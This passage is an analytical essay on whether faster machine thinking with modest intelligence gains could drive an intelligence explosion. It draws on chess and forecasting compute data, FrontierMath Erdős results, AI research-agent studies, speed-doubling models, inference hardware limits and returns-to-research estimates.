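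In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, David Thorstad (2024) uses these results to argue against the intelligence explosion. He argues that exponential growth in computing has led "at best to linear growth in performance" on almost any measure. He adds that if intelligence grew in proportion to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, because the number of transistors in the best circuits rose by that factor. He thinks many readers will find this implausible, and he challenges defenders of the explosion to name a measure of performance that grows exponentially.

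For chess, the same data supply one. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a steady rise in rating is a multiplying rise in the ratio of points won to points lost. Each tenfold increase in computing multiplies that ratio by about four, and a 1,000-fold increase multiplies it by about 65. Written as a formula,

ratio of points won to points lost ∝ (computing power)^0.6.

On this measure, performance still grows more slowly than computing, as Thorstad says, but it grows exponentially when computing does. The same gain looks small in Elo but large as a ratio. Chalmers ran into the same difficulty with the scale of intelligence.

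Weather forecasting gives a comparison that depends less on the choice of scale. An improvement of one degree Fahrenheit is a third of the average error of a three-day forecast in 2017, which was three degrees. According to the trend lines that Thompson and colleagues fitted, a 1,000-fold increase in computing makes a five-day forecast about as accurate as a three-day forecast was before, which gives people preparing for a storm two more days' warning. Whether that counts as a large effect depends on what they can do with the extra time, which the rating scale doesn't measure.

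Extra computing can also make it practical to use a better method that people already know. In the late 1970s, geologists knew how to describe underground rock with wave equations, but computers were too weak to solve the full set for complicated structures. Three-dimensional models became practical by 1982. Thompson and colleagues report that about 70% of wells succeed with such models and 30% to 35% without them.

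Thorstad's argument works well against the claim that intelligence will rise in proportion to computing. It is weaker against Chalmers's fallback, which already assumes that gains in intelligence are limited and requires only that extra speed has large effects. But it does imply that speed must keep multiplying for performance to keep rising at the same rate. A second gain of 730 Elo points, for example, would require another 1,000-fold speedup, or a million-fold in all.

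### More attempts by language models

Chess programs turn time into better play by a method that people designed for the purpose. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can tackle many kinds of problem, so they are closer to the thinkers in Chalmers's claim. A model can use extra time to reason for longer or to make more attempts, and repeated attempts are the easier of the two to analyse. If each has an independent chance p of success, then the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

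1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt has a 3% chance of success, 100 independent attempts will produce at least one success about 95% of the time, but more attempts won't help if the chance is zero.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, looked for this kind of gain on FrontierMath, its set of difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports 32 runs by GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025. From these, Epoch AI ruled out a "gold mine" of further problems that GPT-5 would solve with 100 more chances. It then pooled those runs with others by a range of models, and estimated that the combined share of problems solved would probably level off below 70%. A better model could raise that ceiling, but more tries by the same models would have added little, because their chance of solving most of the remaining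 problems was close to zero.

The problems in FrontierMath have known answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026) introduced a harder test, made up of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that were still unsolved in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom selected them for their interest and difficulty, and chose only conjectures whose solution, if found by a human, would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

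Five models each made one attempt at each of the 68 problems, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) estimate that at this success rate the expected cost of a solution is about $10,000, which they consider modest for an important open problem.

The researchers accidentally tested a larger budget because they underestimated Astra's prices. OpenAI had not yet published them, so the researchers tracked spending using an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts meant to stop at $300 ran to between $545 and $572. With the extra money, Astra solved one more problem, at a cost of $405, which the researchers left out of the official score. Nearly doubling the budget therefore raised the total from two solved problems to three.

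Astra solved the first problem in Bloom's catalogue by finding a counterexample in 27 hours of working time. Erdős had posed the problem in 1931, when he was 18, and later called it "perhaps my first serious problem". Part of the effort in all these attempts went into writing the argument in Lean, which can take much longer than finding it. When an earlier OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

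Epoch AI also made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and varying the set-up. Across all attempts, including the official run, Astra solved five of the 68 problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Working time of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | 8 to 17 hours |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | 20 hours |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | 41 hours |

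All these attempts cost over $220,000, about eleven times as much as the official run. Adamczewski and Bloom conclude that "spending more finds more", which is true, but most of the problems remained unsolved. Astra made 172 further attempts on 56 of these and solved none. If its average chance of success had been 2% per attempt, the probability of 172 failures in a row would have been only about 3%. Its chance on a typical unsolved problem was therefore probably below 2%, and for some problems it may have been zero.

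The repeated successes also suggest that identical copies don't always try the same idea. Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six solutions to problem 74 contain three distinct arguments, and that the four solutions to problem 126 also contain three. The two solutions to problem 1 seem essentially the same. They describe this as a superficial first assessment.

By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had raised the number of solved problems to 17 of the 68, with many of the solutions coming from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). In September, Epoch AI had complained that AI companies disclose little about how they obtain such results. Without knowing the budgets and the number of failed attempts, we can't tell how much of the rise came from longer thinking and how much from better models. The rise does show that at least some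 of the problems Astra failed on could be solved a few weeks later.

### Research without an answer key

A computer can check whether a Lean proof is correct, but much research has no such test. Before answering a question, a researcher may have to choose it, decide what evidence would settle it, and notice when an approach is failing.

An early comparison of people and AI systems on research work found that the AI systems were faster at first but people gained more from each additional hour. In 2024 METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, published RE-Bench, a set of seven engineering problems from machine-learning research. With two hours each, the best AI agents (language models that can write and run programs on their own) scored about four times as high as human experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours in total, divided among separate attempts,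 the experts scored about twice as high as the agents.

Agents have since overtaken experts on several tasks of this kind. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists cases in which agents beat human results at speeding up the training of a small language model, using weak models to train stronger ones, and improving the tools that run automated experiments. In each case, the agent could measure whether a change had helped and keep only the changes that did. Under those conditions, extra time improves results even if most of the agent's ideas are poor.

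Kirgis and colleagues tested what happens without such a measure. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when new data differ from the data a model's predictions are based on. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on the model and more for experiments. One author from each paper then graded the result as a reviewer for a leading conference would.

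The agents did all the engineering, although nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand expected them to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But both reviewers firmly rejected the papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data, the writing, and conclusions that did not follow from the evidence, though they had found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

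More time would probably not have saved either paper, because the agents failed to use the time they had. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours, based on small experiments, then spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no solution of that kind would work. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Their own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims. An extra 24 hours at the end did not change the verdict.

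More careful thinking helped. In trial runs with reasoning mode switched off, the agents skimmed the literature and wrote much worse papers. Kirgis and colleagues tentatively conclude that more reasoning at each step might improve the results further, but that more days or money would not help much. A rerun of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite budgeting problem, spending its $3,000 in just over two days, and it also failed to make a novel contribution.

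The study covers only two papers and five runs, including the trials. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Some of the lead researchers acknowledge that they were known to doubt that runaway self-improvement will soon produce superintelligent AI. But the unspent budgets and abandoned plans are documented and do not depend on the reviewers' tastes.

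Kirgis and colleagues also cite an experiment by Epoch AI researchers that bears on the argument from Vinge's dog. Several leading models played a complex board game 30 times and did not improve, even though they could write down lessons after each game. The threshold reply depends on a mind above the threshold being able to build on its own notes. These models could not do that, at least in this game, and a thousand more games might not have helped.

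### How speed and a small gain in intelligence combine

The failures of current agents do not refute premise 3, because Chalmers's claim concerns a system at least as intelligent as the best human thinkers. A system that stops exploring a research question after five hours, with most of its six days left, has worse judgement than the original researchers, who made progress when they had months. A mind with their judgement and 1,000 times their speed would get through six months of thinking in less than four and a half hours, though it would still have to wait for its experiments to run. The agents' failures do show that speed cannot make up for missing judgement, so present systems would not gain the abilities that premise 3 describes just by running faster.

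More time is most valuable where a system can recognise a good answer when it finds one, as it can to some extent with proofs, programs and chess positions. Without a reliable check, a system that makes 1,000 attempts has no good way to choose among its answers. It could take a majority vote. If errors are independent, a majority of 101 attempts is right about 98% of the time when each attempt is right 60% of the time, but wrong about 98% of the time when each is right only 40% of the time. In the second case, extra thinking makes the system wrong more consistently. AI reviewers might eventually provide a reliable check for research. Those that Kirgis and colleagues used noticed many of the faults that the human reviewers found, but both papers under review were poor, so nobody knows whether the AI reviewers would have accepted a good one.

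New concepts are the hardest case to judge. Bloom expects solutions to most of his 68 problems to contain important new ideas, but he and Adamczewski warn that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everyone had missed. Mathematicians have not yet studied Astra's solutions closely enough to say whether they contain important new ideas. The benchmark also supplies the questions. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering what the crucial intermediate results should be is often much harder than proving them. None of these experiments tests whether extra time helps a machine discover what to prove.

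A modest gain in intelligence could still matter a great deal when combined with speed. Suppose an improvement raises a system's chance of solving a problem from 0.1% to 0.3% per attempt. A single attempt would almost certainly fail both before and after the improvement. But with 1,000 attempts and a way to check the answers, the system's chance of success would rise from 63% to 95%. If the improvement instead raised the chance per attempt from zero to 0.3%, the problem would go from impossible to very likely solved, which speed alone could not have achieved.

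## Whether machine thinking can keep getting faster

Premise 2 is that thinking speed rises greatly. Ten doublings, the example used so far, would make a machine 1,024 times as fast. The argument for a speed explosion is that doublings would come faster and faster once machines design their own hardware. In the purest form of the argument, infinitely many doublings would happen within four years.

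### Infinitely many doublings in four years

Chalmers traces this argument to Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky, but they described different processes. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the price of computing halves every four years, and that it falls faster when more computer scientists work on it. Once machines match human researchers, money can buy more computer scientists. They lower the price, and the same money then buys even more of them. He wrote this as two equations:

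dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

Here c is the size of the research community, counting people and machines, with the human community as 1. x is the computing power a dollar buys, and R is the rate of spending on machines. A is about 0.17, which makes the price of computing power halve every four years when c is 1. If a year's spending would buy a tenth of a human-sized community at the starting price, c reaches infinity after about 11 years. Solomonoff took this to mean that the equations break down near that point, and predicted only that the community would grow at least 100-fold.

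These equations don't require any machine to think faster than a person. They describe what Chalmers calls a population explosion. Solomonoff did add, as an afterthought, that one large machine should achieve more than separate machines with the same total capacity, because its parts could share their thoughts in full detail.

The version about speed is Yudkowsky's. In a 1996 essay that Chalmers quotes, computing speed doubles every two *subjective* years of work. The first machine researchers think at human speed, so their first doubling takes two calendar years. They are then twice as fast, and the next two subjective years take only one calendar year. The one after that takes six months:

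2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so infinitely many fit before the end of the fourth year. The tenth would finish about a day and a half before that year ends.

Chalmers adds intelligence to this schedule. If each machine takes two subjective years to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within four years. After ten generations, the machines are 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent as the first. The 49th generation, the first to pass 100 times the starting intelligence, would arrive less than a microsecond before the four years were up. If the gain in intelligence instead halves with each generation, speed still follows this schedule but intelligence levels off, as in Chalmers's fallback. He accepts that physics rules out an infinite series, but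 he thinks it unlikely that human thinking is near the physical limits, so both speed and intelligence might still go far beyond human levels.

Yudkowsky had already used speed to answer doubts about intelligence. On a mailing list for futurists, Robin Hanson suggested that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each improvement. Yudkowsky (1996) replied that speed could overcome any rise in difficulty without greater intelligence, because "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) That would be true if speed became infinite, but ten doublings of speed barely help with a puzzle that can only be solved by trying every combination.

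Hanson (1996) answered the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for a doubling every two subjective years. Moore's law can't provide that argument, because all the engineers who kept it going thought at human speed, so two subjective years were also two calendar years. Their record is consistent both with progress that depends only on the amount of thinking and with progress that depends on how long it takes to build and equip factories. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky later marked his essay obsolete and no longer endorsed the argument from hardware trends.

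### Harder doublings and slow factories

Two changes to Yudkowsky's schedule show how sensitive it is. Both are illustrations rather than forecasts.

Suppose first that each doubling takes g times as much work as the one before. The designers are twice as fast each time, so the calendar time for a doubling changes by a factor of g/2. If g is below 2, the series still has a finite sum:

total time = 4 / (2 − g) years.

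| g | Time for the first ten doublings | Time for all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 years | 4 years |
| 1.14 | 4.6 years | 4.7 years |
| 1.5 | 7.5 years | 8 years |
| 1.9 | 16 years | 40 years |
| 2 | 20 years | no limit |
| 2.5 | 67 years | no limit |

If each doubling of speed takes exactly twice as much work as the last, the extra work cancels the designers' extra speed, and doublings still arrive every two years. If the work more than doubles each time, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the designers keep getting faster.

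The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. At one doubling every two years, there were between 21 and 22 doublings in that period, so each took about 14% more effort than the last. That makes g about 1.14, which would lengthen the infinite series only from four years to 4.7.

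This estimate is probably too favourable to a speed explosion. Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by spending, which includes equipment, and laboratory equipment does not work faster because its users think faster. They also count transistors, and a chip with twice as many transistors does not necessarily complete a sequence of steps in half the time.

For the other illustration, keep the difficulty constant but add half a year of fabrication to each doubling, which faster thinking cannot shorten. The first doubling now takes 2.5 years, the second 1.5, the third one year and the fourth nine months. The intervals approach six months but never fall below it. The time for n doublings is

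4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) + n/2 years.

Twelve doublings then fit into ten years, making the speedup 4,096-fold. Without the feedback from faster designers, each doubling would take 2.5 years, so only four would fit, making the speedup 16-fold. The feedback still makes a large difference, but growth becomes exponential instead of explosive, with a doubling time of about six months. If the work also gets 14% harder with each doubling, ten doublings fit into the decade instead of twelve.

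A longer fabrication delay weakens the effect considerably. Six doublings fit into ten years if each requires a year of fabrication, but only three fit if each requires two years. With that two-year delay, two would fit even if the designers never got faster.

Even with moderate frictions, a speed explosion could produce a 1,000-fold speedup within about a decade. But these calculations all assume that human engineers can double a computer's speed in about two years, which stopped being true of serial speed long ago.

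### From faster chips to more parallel ones

For about three decades, smaller transistors meant faster chips. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 0.74 megahertz in 1971, and its fastest desktop chip in 2004 ran at 3.8 gigahertz, about 5,000 times as fast, or roughly 12 doublings in 33 years. Two decades later, the fastest desktop chips ran at about 6 gigahertz, which is less than one further doubling.

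The main obstacle was heat. Engineers had kept power use under control by lowering the voltage each time they shrank the transistors. Once they could no longer lower it much, raising the clock speed made the chip hotter. On this measure, g was well above 2, because the industry kept increasing its research into chips while a single doubling took several times as long as before. But manufacturers had also turned their efforts to other goals, so the record does not show what a determined attempt to raise clock speeds would have achieved.

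Chipmakers used the extra transistors to do more calculations at once, which can also speed up a single line of thought. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) gives the example of adding up a list of numbers. One processor needs 1,023 successive additions to total 1,024 numbers. With enough processors, all the pairs of numbers can be added at the same time, then all the pairs of results, and the total is ready after ten rounds. More processors than that do not help, because each round has to wait for the one before. Any calculation takes at least as long as its longest chain of dependent steps, however much hardware is available.

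Modern AI systems depend on this kind of parallel work. A neural network's arithmetic is largely sums of products, which graphics processing units (GPUs) can divide among thousands of small processors. But a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the previous ones. The calculation for each token also passes through the model's layers in order.

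In the same mailing-list discussion as Hanson, Leitl (1996) pointed to a different limit, objecting that chip development was already close to saturation and that memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and processor, was hardly rising. Bandwidth has risen a great deal since then, but moving data is still a large part of what makes language models slow.

### What limits one stream of text

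*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) calculates how quickly a model can produce one stream of text on given hardware. For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. At two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes. Without shortcuts, the hardware has to read all of them for each new token. An H100, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2022, reads about 3.3 terabytes per second, so one would need about 42 milliseconds per token, even if its memory were large enough to hold the model.

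Several GPUs can share the reading, but they then have to combine their partial results about four times in each of the model's 80 layers. Erdil assumes that a message between neighbouring chips takes a microsecond and that the number of messages grows with the square root of the number of chips, N. His simplest model then gives

time per token ≈ 42/N + 0.64 × (√N − 1) milliseconds.

The first term is the time for reading memory, and the second is the time for communication.

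| GPUs | Reading memory | Communication | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 ms | 0 ms | 24 |
| 8 | 5.3 ms | 1.2 ms | 154 |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 235 |
| 104 | 0.4 ms | 5.9 ms | 159 |

The stream is fastest with about 26 GPUs. Quadrupling that number makes it slower, because the extra time the chips spend exchanging results exceeds the time they save on reading. Spending more money therefore cannot increase the speed indefinitely.

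Increasing memory bandwidth speeds up models less than proportionally. According to Erdil, doubling it cuts the time per token by 20% or less when the input is short. Groq's specialised chips have up to 80 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, about 24 times that of an H100, but in 2024 they were only two to three times as fast as the best service on Nvidia chips.

Speed has also improved slowly between GPU generations. Erdil finds that speed at a fixed cost per token rose by about 25% per generation across the V100, A100 and H100. At that rate, one doubling takes about three generations. Nvidia released the V100 in 2017 and the H100, two generations later, in 2022, so a doubling would take nearly eight years rather than two. If those eight years consisted entirely of thinking, Yudkowsky's series would add up to 16 years. With half a year of fabrication for each step, ten doublings would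 take about 21 years. Erdil leaves open whether later chips continue the trend.

Software has given some larger gains. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once, which is faster than producing them one by one. Erdil calculates that this roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at about the same cost. Halving the number of bits used to store each parameter cuts the time per token by around 20%. Designers can't repeat either improvement many times, because guesses further ahead are more often wrong and a parameter needs at least one bit.

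Making a model more intelligent can also make it slower. Erdil's rule of thumb is that a standard model's speed is inversely proportional to the square root of its number of parameters, so a model 100 times as large would run at about a tenth of the speed on the same kind of hardware. If greater intelligence requires larger models, a gain in intelligence would offset some of the gain in speed, whereas Chalmers's schedule assumes that every generation improves in both. Conversely, if engineers can shrink a model to a quarter of its size without making it less capable, they can double its speed.

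### How fast current systems are

Providers rarely run models at top speed because it is cheaper to serve many users together. Each time the hardware reads the model's parameters, it can use them for every request in a batch. Erdil calculates that DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, can generate at most 215 tokens per second when 14 H100s serve a single request. Serving 247 requests at once gives each one 116 tokens per second, at about $1.10 per million tokens. At the same GPU rental price, the single fast stream would cost about $36 per million tokens, over 30 times as much for less than twice the speed.

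Commercial prices show a less steep version of this trade-off. In February 2026, Anthropic introduced a fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 that generated text up to 2.5 times as quickly for six times the price. If price kept rising with speed in the same way, ten times the speed would cost about 90 times as much per token. That month, OpenAI also released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller programming model that ran at more than 1,000 tokens per second on wafer-sized chips from Cerebras.

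An adult reads about 240 words a minute and types about 50. Erdil calculates that 61 tokens per second is an economical speed for the largest models he considers. A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so a model at that speed writes about 2,700 words a minute, which is 11 times as fast as a person reads and more than 50 times as fast as a person types. At 1,000 tokens per second, a model writes almost 190 times as fast as a person reads and about 900 times as fast as a person types.

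These ratios do not measure the speedup factor, s, because a token is not a fixed amount of thought. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps that a person might skip or take in at a glance. People also spend most of their working time on things other than typing. A fairer measure compares how long a person and a machine take to complete the same task.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

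One of the best documented cases is the conversion of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026), who created Bun, describes how he converted it in May 2026 with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Bun contained 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once. In each workflow, one copy wrote or repaired code, at least two others looked for faults in it, and another applied the corrections.

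The copies produced 690 million tokens of output, and the whole job would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, so the copies were about 33 times as fast as the human team in calendar time.

Much of this came from numbers rather than speed. The output averages about 730 tokens per second over the 11 days, far more than one copy of a large model could write. Sumner does not give the speed of a single copy, but suppose it was 60 tokens per second. One copy writing without a break would then have taken 133 days to produce the same output. If three engineers working for a year are equivalent to one engineer working for three years, the gain divides as follows:

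| Who does the work | Calendar time | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| One engineer | 3 years | |
| One copy, writing day and night | 133 days | about 8 times |
| All the copies together | 11 days | about 12 times |

Part of the eightfold gain comes from working longer hours. The single copy could run for all 168 hours of a week, about four times the 40 hours an engineer might work. Hour for hour, it would be only about twice as fast as the engineer, or slightly more than three times as fast at 100 tokens per second.

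This calculation is rough. It ignores the time a single copy would have spent waiting for tests, and it counts the output of reviewers and failed attempts as part of the job. The human figure is an estimate for a project that Sumner says would never have happened without AI. He also works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. But his account suggests that very fast thinking doesn't explain the result.

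Writing speed was not the main constraint either. At their peak, the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, a rate at which the million or so lines that the conversion added would have taken about 13 hours. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, writing the code actually took about two days, and fixing the compiler errors that stopped it from building took about 12 hours. Sumner counted about 16,000 of these errors. Most of the remaining time went on getting the program to start, pass its tests and run on six combinations of operating system and processor.

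Some of the delays had little to do with thinking. Early on, the copies interfered with one another's files, and Sumner had to change their instructions. A single slow search command could freeze the machine's disk for minutes, and some tests used so many resources that they crashed the machine. Sumner monitored the workflows for most of the 11 days and changed their instructions when something went wrong. Once the tests were running on Bun's build servers, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. The Linux version took another day and a half to pass all the tests, and the Windows version took longer.

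The task also suited machines unusually well. The old program specified exactly what the new one had to do, and its test suite of more than a million checks could be used without changes. Sumner reports that the conversion introduced 19 known faults, all of which his team has since fixed. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices.

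### How much room physics leaves

Today's computers are far from the physical limits. Sandberg explains that in ordinary matter, a component that switched more than about 10¹⁵ times a second would use enough energy to break its own chemical bonds. He estimates that current computers switch about 100,000 times more slowly than that, which leaves room for almost 17 doublings. On Yudkowsky's schedule, the seventeenth doubling would finish about 16 minutes before the end of the fourth year, so the limit hardly changes the timing, but it caps the speedup at about 100,000 times. Doing the thinking of the Manhattan Project in one second would take 27 doublings, so some of them would have to come from something other than faster switching.

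More exotic machines could in theory compute much faster. Sandberg cites a limit of about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for a one-litre, one-kilogram computer, but its contents would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang. Nobody knows how to build such a machine, so the limit for ordinary matter is more useful.

The speed of light also limits how large a fast computer can be. A signal can travel only about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond and 300 nanometres in a femtosecond, a millionth of that time. A mind that thinks in very short steps must therefore be very small, or its parts will have to wait for signals from one another. Sandberg notes that long-distance communication is already close to this limit, with signals in optical fibre travelling at about 70% of the speed of light.

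Inside a data centre, however, machine thinking could still get faster. Light covers a metre in about three nanoseconds, while Erdil allows a microsecond, about 300 times as long, for a message between neighbouring chips. Most of that time is spent handling the message rather than moving it. Chips could also use fewer cycles per token. A chip that runs at two billion cycles per second and writes 60 tokens per second goes through more than 30 million cycles for each token, so a design that needed fewer would think faster even if its transistors switched no faster.

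A better algorithm can remove steps from a computation. Sandberg's example is the fast Fourier transform, a method for splitting a signal into its component frequencies. For a signal with N points, the older method takes about N² steps and the fast one takes about N log N. For a million points, that is 20 million steps instead of a trillion, a 50,000-fold speedup for this one task. He reports that better algorithms often contribute 50% to 100% as much as better hardware, but algorithmic improvements are hard to predict because predicting an insight can be as difficult as having it. These improvements also don't require a new factory, so the fabrication delay would not apply.

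The Bun calculation gives a rough estimate of how far current systems are from a 1,000-fold speedup. If one copy running at 60 tokens per second is about eight times as fast as an engineer by the calendar, being 1,000 times as fast would take about 7,000 tokens per second, or about 30,000 counting only working hours. Codex-Spark runs at 1,000 tokens per second, partly because it is a smaller model, and its speed would have to double three to five times to reach those rates. Some models are therefore already ten times as fast as ordinary service. The rest of the speedup would require faster communication between chips, much smaller models of the same ability, or new designs, because GPUs would take decades to supply it at their recent rate of improvement.

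The number of machine thinkers looks easier to increase than their speed. Sandberg fits levelling-off curves to the historical growth in computing power per dollar and finds a 95% chance that it will improve at least another 100,000-fold before it stops. He treats computing power per dollar as a better guide to practical impact than speed alone. As computing gets cheaper, the same money can run more copies, but each copy thinks faster only if the chips can divide its work further without losing the gain to communication. So the trend Solomonoff relied on, that a dollar buys more and more machine researchers, has better support than Yudkowsky's doublings of speed.

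## Whether gains in intelligence would stay modest

Premise 1, that gains in intelligence are limited, might hold only for a while. A mind that thinks 1,000 times as fast as a human can spend the extra time designing better minds. If this works, modest intelligence with great speed would be a brief stage before an ordinary intelligence explosion. Intelligence would stay modest if the returns on this design work diminished quickly enough.

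### Thorstad's case for slower growth

Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence but doubts that they would then improve rapidly until they were hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent. In one model from Bostrom's book, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches 1,000 times its starting level after 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad compares such projections to a 1960 model that implied the world's population would be infinite by 2026. Population growth did accelerate for much of the twentieth century, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at about 11 billion.

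One of his five reasons for doubt is that sustained growth of this kind would be extraordinary, so its defenders need strong evidence and cannot just show that it is possible.

Another reason is that research gets harder as the easier discoveries are made. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond, where anglers catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Rich countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%. AI researchers would face the same problem, because the remaining discoveries would be harder no matter who pursued them.

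His other reasons are bottlenecks, physical constraints and the fact that performance rises slowly as computing power grows. If nine-tenths of a program's work can go faster and the rest cannot, the program can run at most ten times as fast. Better hardware requires mines, factories and energy, and the smallest transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. The argument about performance relies on Thompson and colleagues' data, and its strength depends partly on the choice of scale.

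Some of these reasons also count against large gains in speed. Bottlenecks and physical constraints apply to speed at least as strongly as to intelligence. To make research 1,000 times as fast, designers would have to speed up at least 99.9% of the work. As research gets harder, designing faster machines also takes longer. Performance rises slowly with computing power, which doesn't limit how fast a machine can think but does limit how much it gains by thinking faster. So Thorstad's case makes premise 1 more plausible but casts some doubt on the other three.

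Thorstad also criticises Chalmers's use of Turing to support the proportionality thesis. One example from the start of computing, when all the easy discoveries were still available, cannot show that returns would stay high over many generations of machines. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but far worse at designing computers. It is also not obvious that the gap in design ability between Turing and an average person was small, given how much their results differed.

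These are good objections to the proportionality thesis, but they do not affect the fallback. Thorstad quotes the passage about Turing but stops before the sentence about limited intelligence and great speed, and he does not discuss it. He also accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge", and the fallback does not require gains in intelligence to take research any further than that.

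### Slowing progress at high speed

Even if each improvement takes more work than the last, progress need not slow down, because the number of researchers can grow too. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, its software is twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two such researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress is slowing down. But if the second doubling instead takes three papers, the two researchers finish in six weeks. If the work keeps growing by half each time, every doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total.

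The threshold is the point at which each doubling takes exactly twice as much work as the last. The same threshold applied to the speed explosion, where the designers became faster rather than more numerous.

Economists describe these cases with the returns parameter, r, which is the number of times the level of software doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. The level of software doubles when the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, or when the researchers improve in some other equally useful way. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

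A simple version of the model shows what happens when each researcher also thinks faster. Let A be the level of software, starting at 1, and let s be the speedup factor. The total amount of thinking per year is then proportional to s × A, because better software runs more researchers and each of them thinks s times as fast. Dividing by A^β allows for improvements getting harder to find, which gives

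growth rate of A = s × A^(1 − β), with r = 1/β.

If β is 2, r is 0.5 and returns diminish steeply. With time t in years, the solution is

A = 1 + s × t.

At human speed, the first doubling takes one year, the second two and the third four. At 1,000 times human speed, they take about 9, 18 and 35 hours. Each doubling still takes twice as long as the last, but the time needed to reach any given level is 1,000 times shorter. The same is true for other values of r:

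| r | Time to raise A 1,000-fold at human speed | Time at 1,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 999 years | 1 year |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 2.5 days |
| 2 | 1.9 years | 17 hours |

Evidence that progress would lose speed over time is not evidence that it would be slow by human standards, because even with steeply diminishing returns, a fast enough thinker could do centuries of human research within a year.

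A could rise 1,000-fold through extra copies alone, however, without any gain in intelligence. The calculation also assumes that everything research depends on, including experiments, speeds up by the same factor. That could happen in AI research if all computers became 1,000 times as fast, since its experiments are computations. If only the AIs doing the research became faster, perhaps because they had special chips, they would spend most of their time waiting for results.

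### Estimates of the returns parameter

Eth and Davidson consider what would happen once AI can do all the work of AI research on a fixed stock of hardware. Suppose the first doubling of software then takes a month. If r is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about 30-fold in under a year, which they think is roughly as fast as AI improves now from better software and more hardware combined. If r is 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and progress keeps accelerating until it approaches physical limits.

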